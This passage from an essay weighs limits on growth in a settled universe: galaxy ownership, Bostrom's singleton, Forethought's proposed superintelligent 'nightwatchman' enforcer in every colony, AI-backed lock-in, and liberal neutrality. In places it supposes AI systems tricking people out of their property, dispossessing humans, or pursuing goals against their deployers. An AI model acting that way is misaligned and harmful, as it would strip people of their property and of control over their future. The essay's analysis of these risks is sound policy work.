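Historians disagree about how far the ratio caused the war. Country Studies reports that many observers blame the leaders' failure to agree on a formula that reflected the population. Bou Nassif (2025), in *Lebanon*, also partly blames the system's failure to accommodate the rise of the Shiites, but he describes the war as the product of both internal and external causes. el-Khazen (1991), in *The Communal Pact of National Identities*, traces the country's swings between order and chaos to the overlap between its religious divisions and regional conflicts.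 He adds that Syrian, Egyptian, French and British leaders also had a part in the pact. Other accounts emphasise the armed Palestinian groups based in Lebanon, or interference by Syria and Israel.

The ratio was probably one of several causes of the war. It had been out of date for years, so it doesn't explain why the fighting began in 1975. The equal division of 1989 didn't match the population either, because Muslims were probably a clear majority by then. Lebanon has still not held another official census.

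The case illustrates a difficulty for any fixed share. Communities that have grown will resent a division that ignores their growth, and may become strong enough to overturn it. But adjusting the shares as communities grow would reward growth, which is what fixed shares are meant to prevent. Force may not be necessary either. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that the rich can legally take from the poor by spending money to get favourable laws passed.

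### Whether claims to galaxies would last

A later government might overturn a division simply because it thought the terms unfair. Thomas Kwa's lower price of $250 a galaxy reflects this risk, and he suggested that such a government might shoot down the owners' probes instead of cancelling the sales. A reader pointed out that the probes would already be travelling at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. Kwa suggested catching them with smaller, laser-driven probes but didn't know whether that was feasible. If it isn't, a later government could reverse the sales only for galaxies the owners' probes had not yet left for.

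*On Owning Galaxies* is much more sceptical. It argues that property rights depend on someone's power to enforce them, and that a superintelligent AI would have far more power than any owner or state. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. An AI that nominally respected property could also trick people into signing it away. Several AIs might honour one another's claims, as states honour borders, but not humans' claims. Even an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it was built.

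One reader replied that the old order might survive because nobody would have time to replace it. The executives and officials running the first superintelligent systems would mostly be rich people with a stake in existing property. To seize everything, a chief executive would have to change the AI's instructions in public or conspire with the company's safety researchers, many of whom have quit over lesser disagreements. Another reader answered that the company as a whole might align the AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense. A third thought the company's directors might divide the gains by shareholding because that was an obvious rule to agree on, though he considered this unlikely.

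Another reply came from evolutionary biology. John Maynard Smith studied contests in which "hawks" fight for a prize and "doves" give way. Suppose winning the prize adds 4 points and losing a fight takes away 12. A third type of animal fights when it already holds the prize and gives way when it doesn't. In a population of this third type, each animal averages 2 points per contest. A hawk among them averages 0, because its injuries cancel out its gains, and a dove averages 1. Respect for possession can therefore spread without any government, and wolf packs do keep largely to their own territories.

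This helps explain why property is so common, but it is limited reassurance for someone with a claim on a distant galaxy. The convention is stable only if the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize. A superintelligent AI that could dispossess humans at almost no risk would have no such reason to hold back. The convention also favours whoever already holds the property, so it would protect settlers who had reached a galaxy better than it would protect people on Earth who had only been allocated it.

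### Parties that value growth for its own sake

An agreement that leaves every party better off can deter secret cheating and withdrawal if the other parties would respond in time. It can attract outsiders if they receive enough of the benefit, and it can satisfy a party that has outgrown its share if that party would rather accept a modest increase than risk a fight.

A party that values expansion for its own sake would see slower growth as a loss. It might still accept a truce to avoid a destructive war that would leave it with less, but the truce would then depend on the other parties' ability to defeat it.

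Suppose a cap guarantees a party 1% of all resources. If it breaks the cap, it gets 50% if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A community that mainly wanted long and comfortable lives might be content with 1% and not take the risk. A party that values every unit of resources equally will cheat whenever its chance of success is above 2%, so the others would have to stop more than 98% of attempts. They could also make cheating less attractive by offering it a larger share. If they had a 90% chance of stopping it, they would have to give it 5% of all resources, and if they had a 50% chance, they would have to give it 25%.

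## Who could enforce the limits

A community that values expansion for its own sake will keep looking for a chance to break a cap, so somebody has to watch it and be able to stop it. Possible enforcers differ in what they must observe, how fast they must act and how much goes wrong if they fail. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* covers three possible safeguards against undesirable competition: world government, strong global coordination and an advantage for defenders. In August 2026, Forethought proposed another safeguard, an enforcer inside every colony.

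### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as controlling the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory, and preventing threats to its supremacy. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A year earlier, Bostrom had argued that only a singleton could control evolution, since a smaller power that favoured leisure and art would lose ground to its rivals. Bostrom added that a government that foresaw this might abandon leisure and art before any rival overtook it. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can accept lower output indefinitely.

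Bostrom also explained why people who value ways of life that might be crowded out could not rely on paying privately to preserve them. Stronger competitors might rob them, either openly or by getting unfair laws passed. Their values might change, or their descendants might not share them. Most people also contribute too little because the survival of a way of life is a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they contribute. A singleton could tax the ways of life that threatened to crowd out the others and subsidise the rest. Bostrom preferred this to a general ban because the threatening activities might also be the most efficient way to do some jobs.

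The claim is less sweeping than it sounds because "singleton" is defined so broadly. A world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine and a stable alliance of great powers could all qualify. So could a moral code whose followers favoured one another, if it spread until everyone else was better off adopting it. Almost any arrangement that reliably held every community to a growth cap would count as a singleton. Bostrom shows that restraint by only some communities will not last, but not that the enforcer must be a government.

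A central enforcer has to know what is happening throughout its domain and respond before a rival grows too strong, which the speed of light makes very hard across many star systems. If it governs badly, the whole civilisation suffers. Bostrom pointed out that a badly run state today may lose ground to better-run ones, and that its people can emigrate, copy foreign technology or take inspiration from freer countries. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies. A singleton that ended expansionist selection could therefore also end the benefits of competition between governments. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce this danger.

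He nevertheless thought life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection might continue the trend, but cryptography might make central control harder.

### Deterrence among equals

Communities with no authority above them can police one another, as the United States and China do in *AI 2040*. This becomes unwieldy as their number grows. If each of 100 communities inspected all the others, they would need 9,900 sets of inspections, while a single inspector would need 100. A million communities would need about a trillion. They could share the work, but then each would have to trust reports from the others.

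Enforcers must also punish a breach in time, which may take a lot of resources. Followers of the moral code that Bostrom described could refuse to trade with anyone who broke it, which would take fewer resources than war. This would work well against communities that depend on trade, but not against one that has all the materials it needs and wants only more territory.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, imagines locust-like communities that enjoy building weapons and so, unlike ordinary rivals, have no reason to agree to disarm. If attack is easier than defence, the neighbours of such communities need large arsenals to be safe.

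Goldstein and Salib picture a looser order for a settled universe. Communities form a hierarchy of federations, with wider federations imposing fewer rules. Large regions agree on a basic constitution for peaceful relations, while some planets govern themselves with little outside influence. This would limit the damage from any one bad government. But a growth cap has to apply at the widest level to stop selection between regions, and that level has the fewest rules.

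### Why space might favour defence

Enforcement would matter less if every community could protect itself. If defence had a strong advantage over attack, a community that chose art over weapons could fall far behind its neighbours in wealth and still keep its territory.

Transport is one reason to expect this in space. An invader has to move its forces across light-years and slow them down on arrival, while the defender already has a star's energy available. As a rough estimate from Sandberg's formulas, an invader travelling at 87% of the speed of light needs about 7.5 tonnes of matter at the start for each tonne it brings to a stop at the destination, even with perfect machinery. It uses the rest for launching and braking. All else being equal, a defender could match the invading force with about 13% of the invader's resources.

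At half the speed of light, the invader needs only two tonnes for each tonne that arrives, but the defender gets more warning. If the two sides are ten light-years apart, a defender that sees the launch has ten years to prepare before the invader arrives, compared with about five weeks at 99% of the speed of light.

A conqueror would also have little to gain if owners could destroy their resources first, as Sandberg assumed. But the commenter who put the chance that defence dominates in space at 80% still called these dynamics unclear. Carlsmith was surprised by other people's confidence, though he said he was no expert on the physics.

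An attacker that only wants to destroy, as in Korhonen's comparison with nuclear deterrence, has a much easier task because its projectiles don't need to brake. If attackers can hit fragile habitats from far away, a community might be easy to destroy even if it were impossible to conquer. Its safety would then depend on its ability to retaliate.

If defence dominates, a colony that breaks its growth cap can use that advantage to shut out inspectors. Its neighbours can still stop it from invading their settled systems, so defence dominance supports fixed territories much better than caps on growth inside them.

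Forethought also worries that a protected colony might torture enormous numbers of minds without outsiders being able to stop it, or might destroy everyone by triggering vacuum decay, if physics allows it. Even if each star system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would have about 100 cases on average.

### An enforcer in every colony

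Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and must prevent violations instead of punishing them afterwards. It took the idea of the nightwatchman from a passing suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement, and the name from Nozick, who used it for a state that does little more than protect people and property and enforce contracts. The proposal has five main steps:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system must carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a universal code. Launches might have to wait while people decide on the code, preferably until technology is close to its limits and they know which dangers to guard against.
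2. Once the colony is established, the nightwatchman keeps enough military superiority to defeat any challenger there. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligent AI either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
3. No ship may leave for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman. Ships must also obey any rules against wasteful racing.
4. The nightwatchman or a trusted delegate audits how people use computers and other resources. The code protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or causing astronomical suffering.
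5. A legitimate authority can update the rules, for instance after a universal vote for a new prohibition. Colonies would also share news of any newly discovered way to destroy the universe.

The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens. Apart from that, each colony could govern itself as it pleased.

Local enforcement largely solves the problem of delays caused by distance. Light takes about four hours to travel from the sun to Neptune, so a local nightwatchman could learn of a forbidden launch within hours, while help from even the nearest star would take years to arrive.

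The third step extends the system to new colonies. If every first-generation colony has a nightwatchman, and no ship leaves without one, every later colony will have one too. But a colony that escapes control can send out ships without a nightwatchman, and all the colonies descended from them will also be free of control. With a failure rate of one in a million, 100 billion colonies would produce 100,000 escapes. Forethought therefore asks for complete reliability, which it admits is impossible today. It hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will make it possible. Formal verification can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right or that the program's sensor data is accurate.

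The waiting period in the first step also has a drawback. Goldstein and Salib question a related idea, the "long reflection", in which humanity would work out its values over a long period before taking irreversible steps such as settling the stars. They calculate that at 3% growth the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect before radical change would have to block growth. A ban on leaving the solar system is less drastic, since the economy could keep growing within it. However, the faster-growing communities would have a larger share of the economy when the ban ended.

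Distance also slows the fifth step, because collecting votes from across the Milky Way and sending out the result could take up to 200,000 years. If votes depended on headcount, the community that copied itself fastest could also rewrite the code, and the nightwatchman would enforce the new rules even if they redistributed land to the largest population.

### Forethought's objections to its own proposal

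Forethought acknowledges that its proposal could lock in bad rules. A code that covers too much and is hard to change could end moral and social progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous people evade or rewrite it. Forethought replies that if people adopt a final code at all, they should do so only after careful thought. It adds that the alternatives may lock in far more, such as spreading a single form of life or pleasure everywhere, or letting a wise AI make all the important decisions in each star system. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman may involve close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

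Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw, and each would have overwhelming power over its colony. Using several designs would make it less likely that all the nightwatchmen fail together, but more likely that at least one design is faulty. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that the nightwatchmen fail in every colony. With 100 designs, each guarding 1% of the colonies, there is a 63% chance that at least one design fails, but almost no chance that they all do.

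Whether one design or 100 is safer depends on what a failure would do. If it means local tyranny, both arrangements lose 1% of the colonies on average, but 100 designs almost certainly leave most colonies free. If a single unguarded colony can destroy the universe, 100 designs are far more dangerous than one. Each colony could instead have three nightwatchmen of different designs, which would act only when two agreed. The chance that two or more of the three designs were flawed would be only about 0.03%, though the nightwatchmen would also need a way to settle disputes without fighting.

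The third objection is to surveillance, which some people would consider a serious loss of freedom or privacy even if it worked well. The nightwatchman would have to detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable it, which might mean monitoring every large industrial site. Forethought would vary the scrutiny according to the danger, so that some tax evasion might go undetected but no work on vacuum decay would.

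It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after people had settled every reachable system and cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of contact. But colonies could then cause suffering unchecked, and most lives might come after that point. Stars within a galaxy also stay together, so competition between neighbouring systems could start again.

Forethought says nobody should trust any existing government with this power, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks people will probably be able to build AI that is provably secure and limited to a precise task. Without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the idea.

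### Could an enforcer last for millions of years?

A set of nightwatchmen that enforced one code everywhere would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. He had imagined something similar in 2005, a machine that maintained a few background conditions and that people would hardly notice in daily life. He thought a singleton might be permanently stable once it existed.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* called lock-in one of the weakest points in its author's argument that this century could decide the very long-term future. For lock-in, the author had relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel rather than a thorough technical report. Riedel then wrote a fuller treatment, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

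They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially any mental work that people can, would remove many of the usual causes of institutional change. Rulers die, successors have different aims, and soldiers or officials may refuse to obey. An institution run by AI could store a detailed record of its goals and use AI systems that never age to carry them out. It could check these systems against earlier copies and replace any whose goals had changed. Keeping copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

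Redundancy can make such records extremely durable. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. The majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, that would happen about once in two billion years. These figures assume that errors are independent, and majority voting can't correct a mistake in the original record or a flaw that all the copies share.

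Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself. They claim only that this would be technically feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it.

Goldstein and Salib point out that the argument depends on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Liberal democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights partly to prevent one from emerging. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why people with many different values would agree to create one. AI might make a bargain between these people more credible, but contracts, laws and elections already allow commitments of many strengths and lengths, and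 Goldstein and Salib doubt that the parties would want a permanent one. They also note that AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who deployed them.

The historical point is weaker than the political one, because no past ruler had AI that could replace soldiers and officials. But a cap on growth gives slow-growing communities an unusually strong reason to want a very long commitment. A cap that lapses after 50 years may only postpone the result it was meant to prevent, whereas a trade agreement that lapses after 50 years has still brought 50 years of benefits. Fast-growing communities, whose consent matters most, would want an exit.

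If Goldstein and Salib are right, liberal societies are fairly safe from permanent tyranny, but they are also unlikely to create the authority Bostrom thought necessary. Goldstein and Salib accept much of this trade-off. They value democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers peacefully and reverse bad policies, and they think this ability will matter more as the future becomes less predictable. An enforcer that voters can abolish is much less dangerous, but it can't guarantee a cap will last.

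Carlsmith doubts that anyone could constrain competition for long without freezing society. The enforcer would have to anticipate internal conflicts, changes in its surroundings and gradual shifts in values, while still allowing people to learn and experiment. Selection also operates at many levels at once, and agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage at each level, even within the enforcing institution.

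### What each limit requires someone to watch

The amount of surveillance depends heavily on the rule.

| Limit | What the enforcer has to watch |
|---|---|
| Fixed territories | Ships leaving for other people's systems |
| Speed limit | The speed of every ship and the length of its stops |
| Ban on selling shares | Sales, loans, long leases and advance sales of output |
| Wealth tax | The value of everything each owner holds |
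| Cap on energy use | The total power each system uses |
| Cap on population or copies | Births, and the minds running on every sizeable computer |

Fixed territories need the least enforcement, provided launches are hard to hide. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes as much energy as humanity now uses in about eight days, even with perfect efficiency. If a probe that could found a colony weighed only a gram, a large power station could supply the energy in about four hours, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites. Forethought also expects the amount of surveillance to depend on the minimum needed to build and launch a fast probe.

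Neighbours could roughly check a cap on energy use by telescope, without knowing how anyone lived. A civilisation that uses most of its star's light must give off that energy again as heat, and astronomers already look for such heat in other galaxies. Neighbours would learn of a breach years late, though, and a community could still grow under the cap by using its energy more efficiently.

A cap on copies requires much closer inspection. A computer running a million minds may look the same from outside as one running weather forecasts, and inspectors also have to decide what counts as a separate mind. Forethought's code would already require some such inspection, because nobody can rule out hidden suffering without knowing what the computers are doing. The rules are also hard to define. A reader's comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the supplement as saying that advanced AI might need considerable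 thought to work out exactly what counts as torture and slavery.

However, the code forbids suffering only on an astronomical scale. If that meant at least a billion minds, inspectors could ignore a computer that could run only 10,000, unless many such computers were working together. Under a cap of a million minds, someone already at the cap could use the same computer to exceed it by 1%, so inspectors would have to find it. Adding the cap would therefore bring many more computers under inspection and give the nightwatchman much more to enforce than the narrow code on which Forethought's support depends.

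## Whether the limits are neutral between ways of life

Whoever imposes a growth cap has to explain to fast-growing communities why they should accept it. The cap might be a fair ground rule, like a speed limit that lets drivers with different destinations share a road. Or it might express a value judgment that growth matters less than what it crowds out.

### The charge against growth caps

A law that limited every couple to two children would apply the same rule to everyone but burden only those who wanted more. It would not affect a community where couples want one or two children. In a community where couples want six because they believe God commands large families, each couple would have to have four fewer than they want.

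The burden also falls on what these people care about most. A missionary faith values new believers as an end in itself, because it regards each of them as a soul saved. A community that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible sees new happy minds as the main purpose of having resources. A cap protects people who are content with what they have and requires them to give up nothing, and they are also the people most likely to propose one. The growing community can fairly complain that its neighbours have used the law to impose their own contentment on everyone. It also has reason to be suspicious, because the Familiants Laws and Alberta's limits on Hutterite land both targeted a religious minority.

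Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what neutrality means. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political philosopher Alan Patten (2012) distinguishes four ways a state can be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning people's ideas of what makes a life worthwhile. The last column of the table applies his definitions to a growth cap.

| Kind of neutrality | A policy breaks it if | Does a growth cap break it? |
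|---|---|---|
| Aim | it aims to make one conception more or less successful | Yes, if the purpose is to hold back communities that value growth; no, if it is only to prevent waste or war |
| Justification | the main reason for it is a judgement about a conception's worth | Yes, if the reason is that growth for its own sake is worthless |
| Effects | it makes one conception more or less successful, with no offsetting help for its rivals | Yes |
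| Treatment | it accommodates some conceptions more than others | Disputed |

The first two tests depend on the lawmakers' reasons, so the same cap could pass or fail. Patten thinks these tests are too lenient. A government would pass both if it established an official church only to strengthen its own authority, without judging whether the religion was true. It would also pass if it capped a sect's growth for the sake of public order.

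The test of effects is too strict, because almost no policy passes it. Freedom of choice, for example, makes it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to survive than it would be in a society that locks people into them. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals do not think they owe these people special compensation.

Patten prefers the test of treatment, which he illustrates with sports. A council opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want softball and only a few want cricket, so the cricketers never find enough players. The council is still neutral because it gave both groups the same permission. A special tax on lacrosse would not be neutral, even though anyone could avoid it by giving up lacrosse, because it singles out an activity that only some people value.

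A birth cap sets the same limit for everyone, but it restricts an activity that is central to some ways of life and unimportant in others. An equal share of resources is more neutral, since nearly every way of life needs resources and each community can decide how to use its share.

Patten accepts that a special burden may be fair if it is necessary for a just society. But he thinks the state needs an especially strong reason to burden people's religious or family commitments, and for religion it should choose the least burdensome means. A birth cap would fail that standard if a milder rule, such as making each community live on its own territory, gave enough protection.

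### Open competition also has winners

Defenders of caps can reply that leaving growth alone is not neutral either. Without a cap, communities that want to grow gain a larger share of the future at the expense of communities that care about other things. Patten raises a similar objection to his own view, that standing by while a bully beats up a weakling is an odd way to be neutral.

Authorities also intervene under open competition. When settlers claim a star system and officials keep everyone else out, the officials are using force to support a rule of first occupation. American lawyers have had a similar argument about *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the judges had mistaken the existing distribution of property for a natural one, and so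 regarded government inaction as neutral. David Bernstein questioned this history in "Lochner's Legacy's Legacy". In "Reply Lochnering" (2003), Sunstein accepted that his article was not legal history, but still held that the judges had used the common law as a baseline for questioning legislation.

The argument is stronger in space, whatever those judges believed. Nobody owns a galaxy yet, and people will own one only if somebody creates and enforces rules of ownership, so no set of rules is the natural one.

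Markets also come with a standard of success. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the usual economic case for markets measures welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. Someone who thinks pleasure or friendship matters regardless of what people prefer could judge the same market outcome very differently.

The reply shows that no rule affects every way of life equally, but that does not make all rules equally fair. A slow-growing community that loses its share of the universe may keep its land, members and customs, whereas under a birth cap officials may punish a couple for having a child. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) argues that laws may affect people unequally, but that anyone whom the law coerces must have sufficient reason of their own to comply. A cap would therefore be fair only if growing communities had such a reason.

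### Limits that each community could accept

Communities might accept limits on their growth out of reciprocity, each on condition that the others do the same. This idea of reciprocity comes from Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a passage quoted in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Rawls says modern democracies contain many incompatible yet reasonable doctrines, none of which citizens generally share. He concludes that citizens should settle basic political questions on terms they could reasonably expect others to accept as free and equal people.

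Growing communities gain more from a reciprocal limit than the charge suggests, because it also binds rivals that grow faster. A sect that doubles every 20 years by having large families will outgrow its human neighbours, but it could not keep up with digital minds that double every day. It therefore has its own reason to accept a general limit. Only the fastest-growing community lacks this reason, because it has no faster rival.

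The parties would still have to agree on what counts as an equal limit. Suppose a sect of 1,000 people grows by 4% a year and its neighbour, with 10 million people, has stopped growing. If the rule is zero growth for everyone, the sect stays at 1,000 and can object that its neighbour accepted a limit only after it had finished growing. If the rule is a maximum of 10 million people per community, the sect can keep growing at the same rate for about 230 years. Both rules are reciprocal, so the parties would need some other reason to choose between them.

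Reciprocity fails completely with a party that rejects equal standing. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls accepts that people who reject constitutional democracy and its criterion of reciprocity will also reject his idea of public reason, and that they may see politics as a relation between friends and foes. A community that regards outsiders as raw material, or believes that it alone has a right to the universe, has no interest in terms that others could accept. Rawls would call its doctrine unreasonable. Other communities might be entitled to restrain it, but they could not expect it to accept their reasons.

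Patten reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He bases neutrality on each person's fair opportunity to live by their own values, so the state does not owe neutral treatment to views whose holders would deny others this opportunity. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a view would be claiming an opportunity that he wanted to deny to everyone else.

This exception covers conquerors, but not every community that a cap would restrain. A peaceful community with large families may accept its neighbours as equals and affect them only through its numbers. Its neighbours cannot dismiss it as unreasonable just because it grows, and would have to offer it terms it could accept.

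### Agreement before anyone knows who will win

A second defence is that everyone would have agreed to the limits before knowing how competition would turn out. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) defined the principles of justice as those that free and rational people, pursuing their own interests, would accept in an initial position of equality. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, their social position or even their own values. Real communities might need less ignorance than that, because before expansion begins they may not know who will grow fastest, even though they know what they value.

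If 100 communities could either divide all resources equally or compete, with each having a one-in-100 chance of winning everything, their choice would depend on how they value resources. In the table, owning everything is worth 1.

| What the community values | Worth of a guaranteed 1% | Worth of a 1% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit less than the last (square root of its share) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
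| Every unit equally | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Only complete control | 0 | 0.01 |

A community that mainly wants a secure home for its way of life, like the one in the first row, values the guarantee ten times as much as the gamble. A community that values every unit equally is indifferent between the two, but would choose the guarantee if competition wasted resources. The third community prefers the gamble no matter how small its chance of winning. It might be a faith that sees no value in a universe with any unbelievers left, or a ruler who cannot tolerate an equal.

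A community's willingness to agree also depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. If competition used up a fifth of all resources, a community that valued every unit equally would choose to compete if it thought its chance of winning was above 1.25%. The community in the first row would have to think its chance was above 11%. The parties therefore have to make the agreement before anyone seems to be ahead, and a community that overestimates its chances may refuse even then.

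Goldstein and Salib use a similar comparison to defend liberal democracy. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a future worth half the highest possible value. That is worth 10% on average, so Goldstein and Salib would prefer a liberal society that was certain to achieve 45%, or even 15%. But this calculation assumes that the group judges both systems by the same measure of value. A faction might expect its own values to get 1% of the future under liberalism, and half of it if a coup with a 20% chance of success worked. It would compare 1% with 10% and choose the coup.

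Rawls's full veil of ignorance removes this problem, because people who don't know their own values can't know whether they would want to gamble. But hiding people's values makes the veil controversial. Patten quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection that Rawls's initial position presupposes an individualistic ideal, in which the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path without interference, as long as they respect others' rights. A missionary wants more than that, and if he has to forget his mission while choosing the rules, he may not see the result as his own choice.

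### Protecting some values openly

A third defence gives up the claim that the limits are neutral. Its supporters hold that friendship, play and conscious experience are worth having, and that nobody needs to respect a competition that destroys them. Bostrom's idea of taxing ways of life that threaten to crowd out others is one example. This defence explains why a falling share might matter, and it can justify restraining a community that would refuse any agreement.

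It is also compatible with giving neutrality considerable weight. Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. He thinks a modest subsidy that saved opera from disappearing might be defensible because it would cost each taxpayer very little, though it would still be slightly unfair to people who dislike opera.

The same argument could support small protected reserves. If 1,000 slow-growing communities each received a permanent millionth of all resources, everyone else would give up only 0.1%. A guaranteed minimum like this would restrict fast-growing communities much less than a ceiling on their numbers would. However, the reserves' neighbours would have nearly a thousand times their combined resources, and the reserves would depend entirely on defence dominance or a reliable enforcer.

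Larger restrictions are harder to defend in this way. Somebody has to choose which values to protect, and Patten doubts that real governments would choose reliably. He adds that even a wise choice would be unfair to people who do not change their minds. They bear the policy's burdens without benefiting from it, and their own way of life becomes harder to pursue as others abandon it. If members of an expansionist community never learned to prefer art to growth, a cap would only frustrate them.

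The defence has little force as an explanation to that community, because it relies on values the community does not share. Expansionists can also argue in the same way that, if happy lives are good, a cap that prevents billions of them destroys something worth protecting.

### What the number in a cap assumes

To set a population cap, the authorities have to choose a number, and any number favours some views about population over others. A simple model shows how. Let N people share a fixed stock of resources R equally, so that each consumes c = R/N. Let c₀ be the consumption at which a life is only just worth living, and let each person's welfare be:

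w = ln(c / c₀)

Total welfare is then:

W = N × ln(R / (N × c₀))

An extra person adds their own welfare, ln(c/c₀), to the total but leaves less for everyone else, whose combined welfare falls by 1. Total welfare therefore peaks when ln(c/c₀) = 1, so each person consumes e (about 2.7) times the minimum, c₀. The table uses a resource level that puts this peak at 10 billion people.

| Population | Consumption (multiples of c₀) | Average welfare | Total welfare (billions) |
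|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 billion | 1.4 | 0.31 | 6.1 |
| 10 billion | 2.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 billion | 5.4 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 million | 272 | 5.6 | 0.56 |

A cap of 1 billion, one tenth of the population at the peak, makes average welfare 3.3 times as high and cuts total welfare by two thirds.

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, this cap is a disaster. The right limit is 10 billion, though each person would then live much closer to the minimum. The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per person, so it favours 1 billion over 10 billion. But it also favours 100 million over 1 billion, and in this model it goes on favouring smaller populations until one person owns everything. (The model leaves out the benefits of company and the division of labour.)

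Neither view makes 1 billion the ideal number, but a critical-level view could. On this view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some level k above zero. The best population is the total view's 10 billion multiplied by e^(−k), which is 1 billion if k is about 2.3 and 5 billion if k is about 0.7. Officials might settle on 1 billion as a political compromise without thinking about k, but the cap would still prevent lives that would have been worth living.

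Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On the simplest version, the 9 billion people whom the cap prevents lose nothing, because they never exist. If 1 billion people are alive when the cap begins, each keeps ten times as much consumption as they would in a population of 10 billion. The cap harms only the people who wanted to have more children or create more minds, so their interests become the main argument against it. If 10 billion people are already alive, reducing the population to 1 billion by deleting digital minds would harm those minds. Waiting for deaths to outnumber births might take a very long time.

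Person-affecting views give less guidance about later centuries, because a cap changes who is born. Most people alive 500 years later would not have existed without the cap, so it cannot have made them better or worse off. Many supporters of these views also think that it is wrong to create a miserable life, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy one. In the model, that would justify a limit of 27.2 billion, above which lives would not be worth living, but not a lower limit.

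An imagined agreement in advance cannot settle the number either, because the answer depends on whom the designers choose to consult. People who know they will exist would choose the cap, since it gives them a welfare of 3.3 instead of 1. If the designers consult 10 billion possible people, each has only a one-in-ten chance of existing under the cap. Counting non-existence as zero, each can expect a welfare of 0.33 with the cap and 1 without it, so they would reject the cap.

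The total view's answer also depends on how much each person gains from extra resources. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggests that extra years of life, unlike extra luxuries, may not lose value as they add up. If welfare rose in direct proportion to consumption above the minimum, so that w = c/c₀ − 1, total welfare would be R/c₀ − N, so each additional person would lower it. The cap of 1 billion would then raise total welfare by about half instead of cutting it by two thirds.

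Supporters of open growth also have views on population ethics. Goldstein and Salib strongly favour futures with far more people, all far richer, though they say this in a footnote and present their theory as one about institutions, not about which outcomes are best. They contrast their preference with "easygoing liberalism", a view criticised by MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose holders would be mostly satisfied with about ten times the present population living richer and freer lives than people in today's rich countries. Once resources are fixed and technology stops improving, adding people leaves less for each person, so supporters of growth also have to decide how many people are enough.

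### How much each limit presupposes

Property rules presuppose the least. They forbid communities to seize what others hold, which a monastery and a mining company can both accept. Someone still has to decide who holds what at the start, either by equal shares, on the view that all claimants count equally, or by first occupation, on the view that arriving first creates a right. Goldstein and Salib, who call equal allocation illiberal, would accept first occupation, but a community that arrived second might not. Any property rule also presupposes an authority that honours old titles, as the dispute over *On Owning Galaxies* shows. A ban on selling shares adds a judgement about what is good for their owners.

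Territorial rules also depend on the assumptions that a group may hold land collectively and that its children may have to live with the results of their parents' choices. The rules leave people free to decide how many children to have, so a community that believes in large families can have them if it supports them from its own resources. People who believe that land belongs to everyone would object to the group's claim to its territory.

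Equal caps require considerably more assumptions. To set them, the authorities must decide how many people are enough, what counts as one mind, and whether the limit should be equal for each person or for each community. Any answer to these questions favours some communities over others.

Bans on particular values depart furthest from neutrality, because they condemn what people want. A ban on torture or slavery instead forbids conduct, and it protects victims who have not agreed to that conduct. Officials enforcing a ban on locust-like values would have to know why a community was expanding as well as how fast.

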